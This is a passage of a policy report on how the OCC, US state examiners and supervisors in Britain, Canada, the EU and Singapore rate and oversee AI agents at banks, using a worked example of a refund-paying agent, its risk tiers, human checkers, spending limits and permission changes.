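The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. A bank may rate a use by its potential consequences, how much decision-making the bank has delegated to the AI, and how much human oversight there is. Technical sophistication matters less. According to Morrison Foerster, other relevant factors include whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data are, and how many permissions the tool has.

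Suppose a bank uses the same language model in four ways.

| What the agent may do | Worst single mistake | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for staff to send | A confusing letter | A person reads every letter |
| Recommend refunds of up to $5,000 | $5,000 | A clerk approves each one |
| Pay refunds of up to $50 | $50 | A supervisor watches |
| Pay refunds of up to $5,000 | $5,000 | None until the next day |

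The first use clearly carries the least risk and the last carries the most, although the technology is identical. The middle two are harder to rank because the agent that can cause the larger loss also has less freedom to act. A bank has to decide whether the size of the potential loss or the agent's freedom to act matters more, and sensible banks could disagree.

The Canadian supervisor, OSFI, wants banks to rate a model before they take controls into account. The OCC's approach counts human oversight in the rating, so a bank could move an agent to a lower tier by adding a clerk who approves its decisions. If the agent handles 100,000 claims a year, the clerk faces about 274 a day. At five minutes each, checking them takes 23 hours, which is a day's work for three people. One clerk with an hour and a half to spare has 20 seconds per claim and will approve nearly everything. The rating should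 therefore depend on how much checking the clerk can do.

### Not a separate risk, and not a new rule

The OCC says examiners should treat AI as something that can create or amplify the risks a bank already manages, not as its own risk category. A wrong refund is therefore an operational loss, and an unlawful refusal is a compliance problem. Banks do not need a separate risk appetite for AI, though Morrison Foerster notes that boards may set one.

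This position is closer to the enterprise camp than to the model risk camp, because it makes every risk department responsible for AI. But the OCC also says it does not require banks to add up their AI risk. If 50 agents run on one vendor's model and that model fails, the losses could appear under several headings without anyone connecting them. The framework's reporting component partly addresses this by suggesting that internal reports could include concentrations.

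Banks have no duty to follow the OCC's framework. The OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster points out that the framework still gives banks an idea of what examiners may consider. Banks that know the likely questions will prepare answers, and over time examiners could come to expect those answers. Something similar happened with the 2011 guidance, which was not binding either.

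### The refund agent under both arrangements

Suppose the agent handles 100,000 claims a year, can pay up to $50 per claim and pays $30 on average.

Under the first arrangement, the model risk team tests the agent on 3,000 past claims that experienced staff have settled. The agent wrongly refuses 60 of them, or 2%. When the team compares groups of customers, it finds that the agent wrongly refuses 24 of the 300 claims from people who write in limited English, or 8%, compared with 36 of the other 2,700, or 1.3%. If the year's claims are similar, about 800 customers with limited English will lose refunds they deserve. The team refuses to approve the agent until the developers fix this.

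Under the second arrangement, senior managers accept the vendor's figure of 98% and spend the meeting on what happens if the agent goes wrong. The head of operations asks for a daily refund limit of $20,000, more than twice the usual total. If a software fault later made the agent pay out $50 every second, the bank would lose $180,000 in an hour without the limit. With the limit, payments would stop in under seven minutes. Testing the agent on past claims one at a time would not have suggested this control.

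| Risk | Model risk team in charge | Senior leaders in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair refusals | Catches them by testing groups separately | Probably miss them |
| Runaway payments | May miss them | Catch them with a daily limit |
| Access to more customer data than the agent needs | Probably misses it | Catch it if the security and privacy heads attend |
| Failure of the vendor | Notices the dependence, but has no power to arrange a replacement | Catch it and pay for a fallback |
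| Many agents on one vendor's model | Catches it if the inventory lists vendors | Catch it if someone prepares the list |
| New permissions after approval | Misses them unless they trigger a review | Miss them unless someone reports them |

Both arrangements share the weakness in the last row. Three months after approval, the technology team lets the agent update customers' bank details, because many refunds fail when those details are out of date. Paying refunds and updating details are each fairly safe alone, but together they let a fraudster who has taken over a customer's account redirect the refund. The validators have no reason to look again because the language model has not changed, and the committee has already approved the agent.

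In its first component, the OCC suggests that a bank record an agent's permitted actions before use and again after any material change. The simplest way to enforce this is to have the technology team grant a new permission only after the agent's owner has updated the record, which then goes back to the specialists.

For this agent, a mixed arrangement is clearly better than either alone. The validators should make the final judgment on how often it is wrong and for whom, and senior managers should decide the limits and the fallback.

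### Britain, Canada, the EU and Singapore

Other supervisors have also had to choose between extending their model rules and writing separate ones for AI.

| Place | Approach | How it would treat the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Principles for models of any technology, at banks that use internal models for capital | Probably as a model |
| Canada | Model guideline that includes AI, from May 2027 | As a model, with controls that depend on its risk rating |
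| EU | AI law based on use, alongside banking rules and a law on digital resilience | Probably not as high-risk, but customers must know they are dealing with AI |
| Singapore | Guidelines for AI itself, which the central bank proposed in November 2025 | As an AI use that the bank must record and rate |
| US (national banks) | Outside the model guidance, but within the OCC's examiner framework | As a source of operational, compliance and other existing risks |

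Britain and Canada start from model risk but connect it to a bank's wider governance. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework. Neither country has solved the problem of permissions, which the usual model tests do not cover. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British authorities for waiting to see how AI in finance develops, and called for stress tests designed around AI.

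The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. Assessing an individual's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, while detecting financial fraud is exempt. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Banks can meet some of these duties through the governance rules they already follow. The EU's digital resilience law, in force since January 2025, covers failures of technology vendors, so it still applies to a refund agent that falls outside the AI Act's strictest rules.

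Singapore's proposal comes closest to the view that AI belongs under enterprise risk management. It makes boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk, and covers generative models and agents. Institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The proposal gives complexity more weight than the OCC does, so a sophisticated drafting assistant might rank higher in Singapore than at an American bank.

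### The state examiners' guide

US states have moved faster than the federal agencies. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a guide for state examiners on 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC's framework. It covers AI at state-chartered banks and at nonbank firms with state licences (Targeted News Service, *CSBS Announces AI Supervisory Framework*, 2026). It sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The guide also includes generative systems, which federal model guidance omits (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

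State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, but most of the largest banks have national charters and answer to the OCC. The guide matters most for smaller banks, many of which have less than the $30 billion in assets at which the April guidance becomes most relevant.

Those banks mostly use AI to summarise emails and draft documents. One banker quoted in Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* thinks agents may eventually move customers' money, but says the industry's risk management is not yet ready for that. The banker wants an outside body to accredit vendors' agents. This would help small banks, which cannot afford to test an agent thoroughly themselves, but the accreditor could assess only the agent, not the permissions each bank gives it.

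### Is there a supervisory gap?

Critics say that the agencies have left the riskiest technology without a standard. American Banker questions whether banks know which AI tools their employees use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work computers. A group of state attorneys general has taken the complaint to Congress. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

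The agencies promised in April to ask the public about banks' use of AI. Reuters still described the request as planned on 12 June, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since. The request would only collect opinions before the agencies decide whether to act, so it would not close the gap.

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, accepts that federal guidance stopped short of rules but argues that examiners don't need a new text because they already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely. The Daily Record's account supports this. Examiners have been asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and one source said the subject now comes up in every examination. Examiners rely on existing frameworks for vendors, consumer protection and models.

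A second reply is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The Daily Record's sources say AI moves much faster than regulators can learn about it and write rules. Bowman of the Federal Reserve said in May that supervisors should consider whether their guidance is fit for the future. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that by July she wanted lighter oversight of low-risk uses. Industry has also helped write voluntary standards. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes a risk management framework and a shared lexicon from a partnership between government and financial firms.

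The replies show that supervisors are paying attention, but not that they have a standard. Two examiners may accept different answers to the same question about a refund agent, and a bank cannot know in advance which answer is good enough. The OCC's framework and the state guide should reduce that problem. The speed of change in AI is a good reason to avoid rules about particular techniques, but a principle such as "write down what the agent may do" will not go out of date with the next model.

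### Can examiners act on what they find?

The other objection is that examiners may find a problem but be unable to make the bank fix it. This concern prompted the call in the Senate, reported by Law360, to scrap the new limits on supervisory criticism.

The OCC and the FDIC reply that the limits will focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and paperwork, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes the result as a shift of responsibility to the banks.

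Even if the refund agent wrongly paid all 100,000 claims at the full $50, the bank would lose $5 million in a year, which is not material for a large bank. The 800 customers with limited English would lose about $24,000 in total from its refusals. An examiner who discovered the pattern could not show a risk of material financial harm, so unless the bank had broken the law, the finding would be only an observation that the bank may decline to act on. If the refusals discriminated unlawfully or broke the rules on correcting payment errors, the examiner could demand a remedy.

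The limits therefore weaken oversight most when an agent lawfully harms customers in small amounts. They matter less for an agent that approves large loans, because the bank's own money is at risk. The effect on security oversight is somewhere in between. Excessive permissions cause no loss until someone exploits them, so an examiner who has to wait until material harm is reasonably likely may get the evidence only shortly before the loss. Regulators are already examining how Anthropic's Mythos model could be used against banks' older systems.
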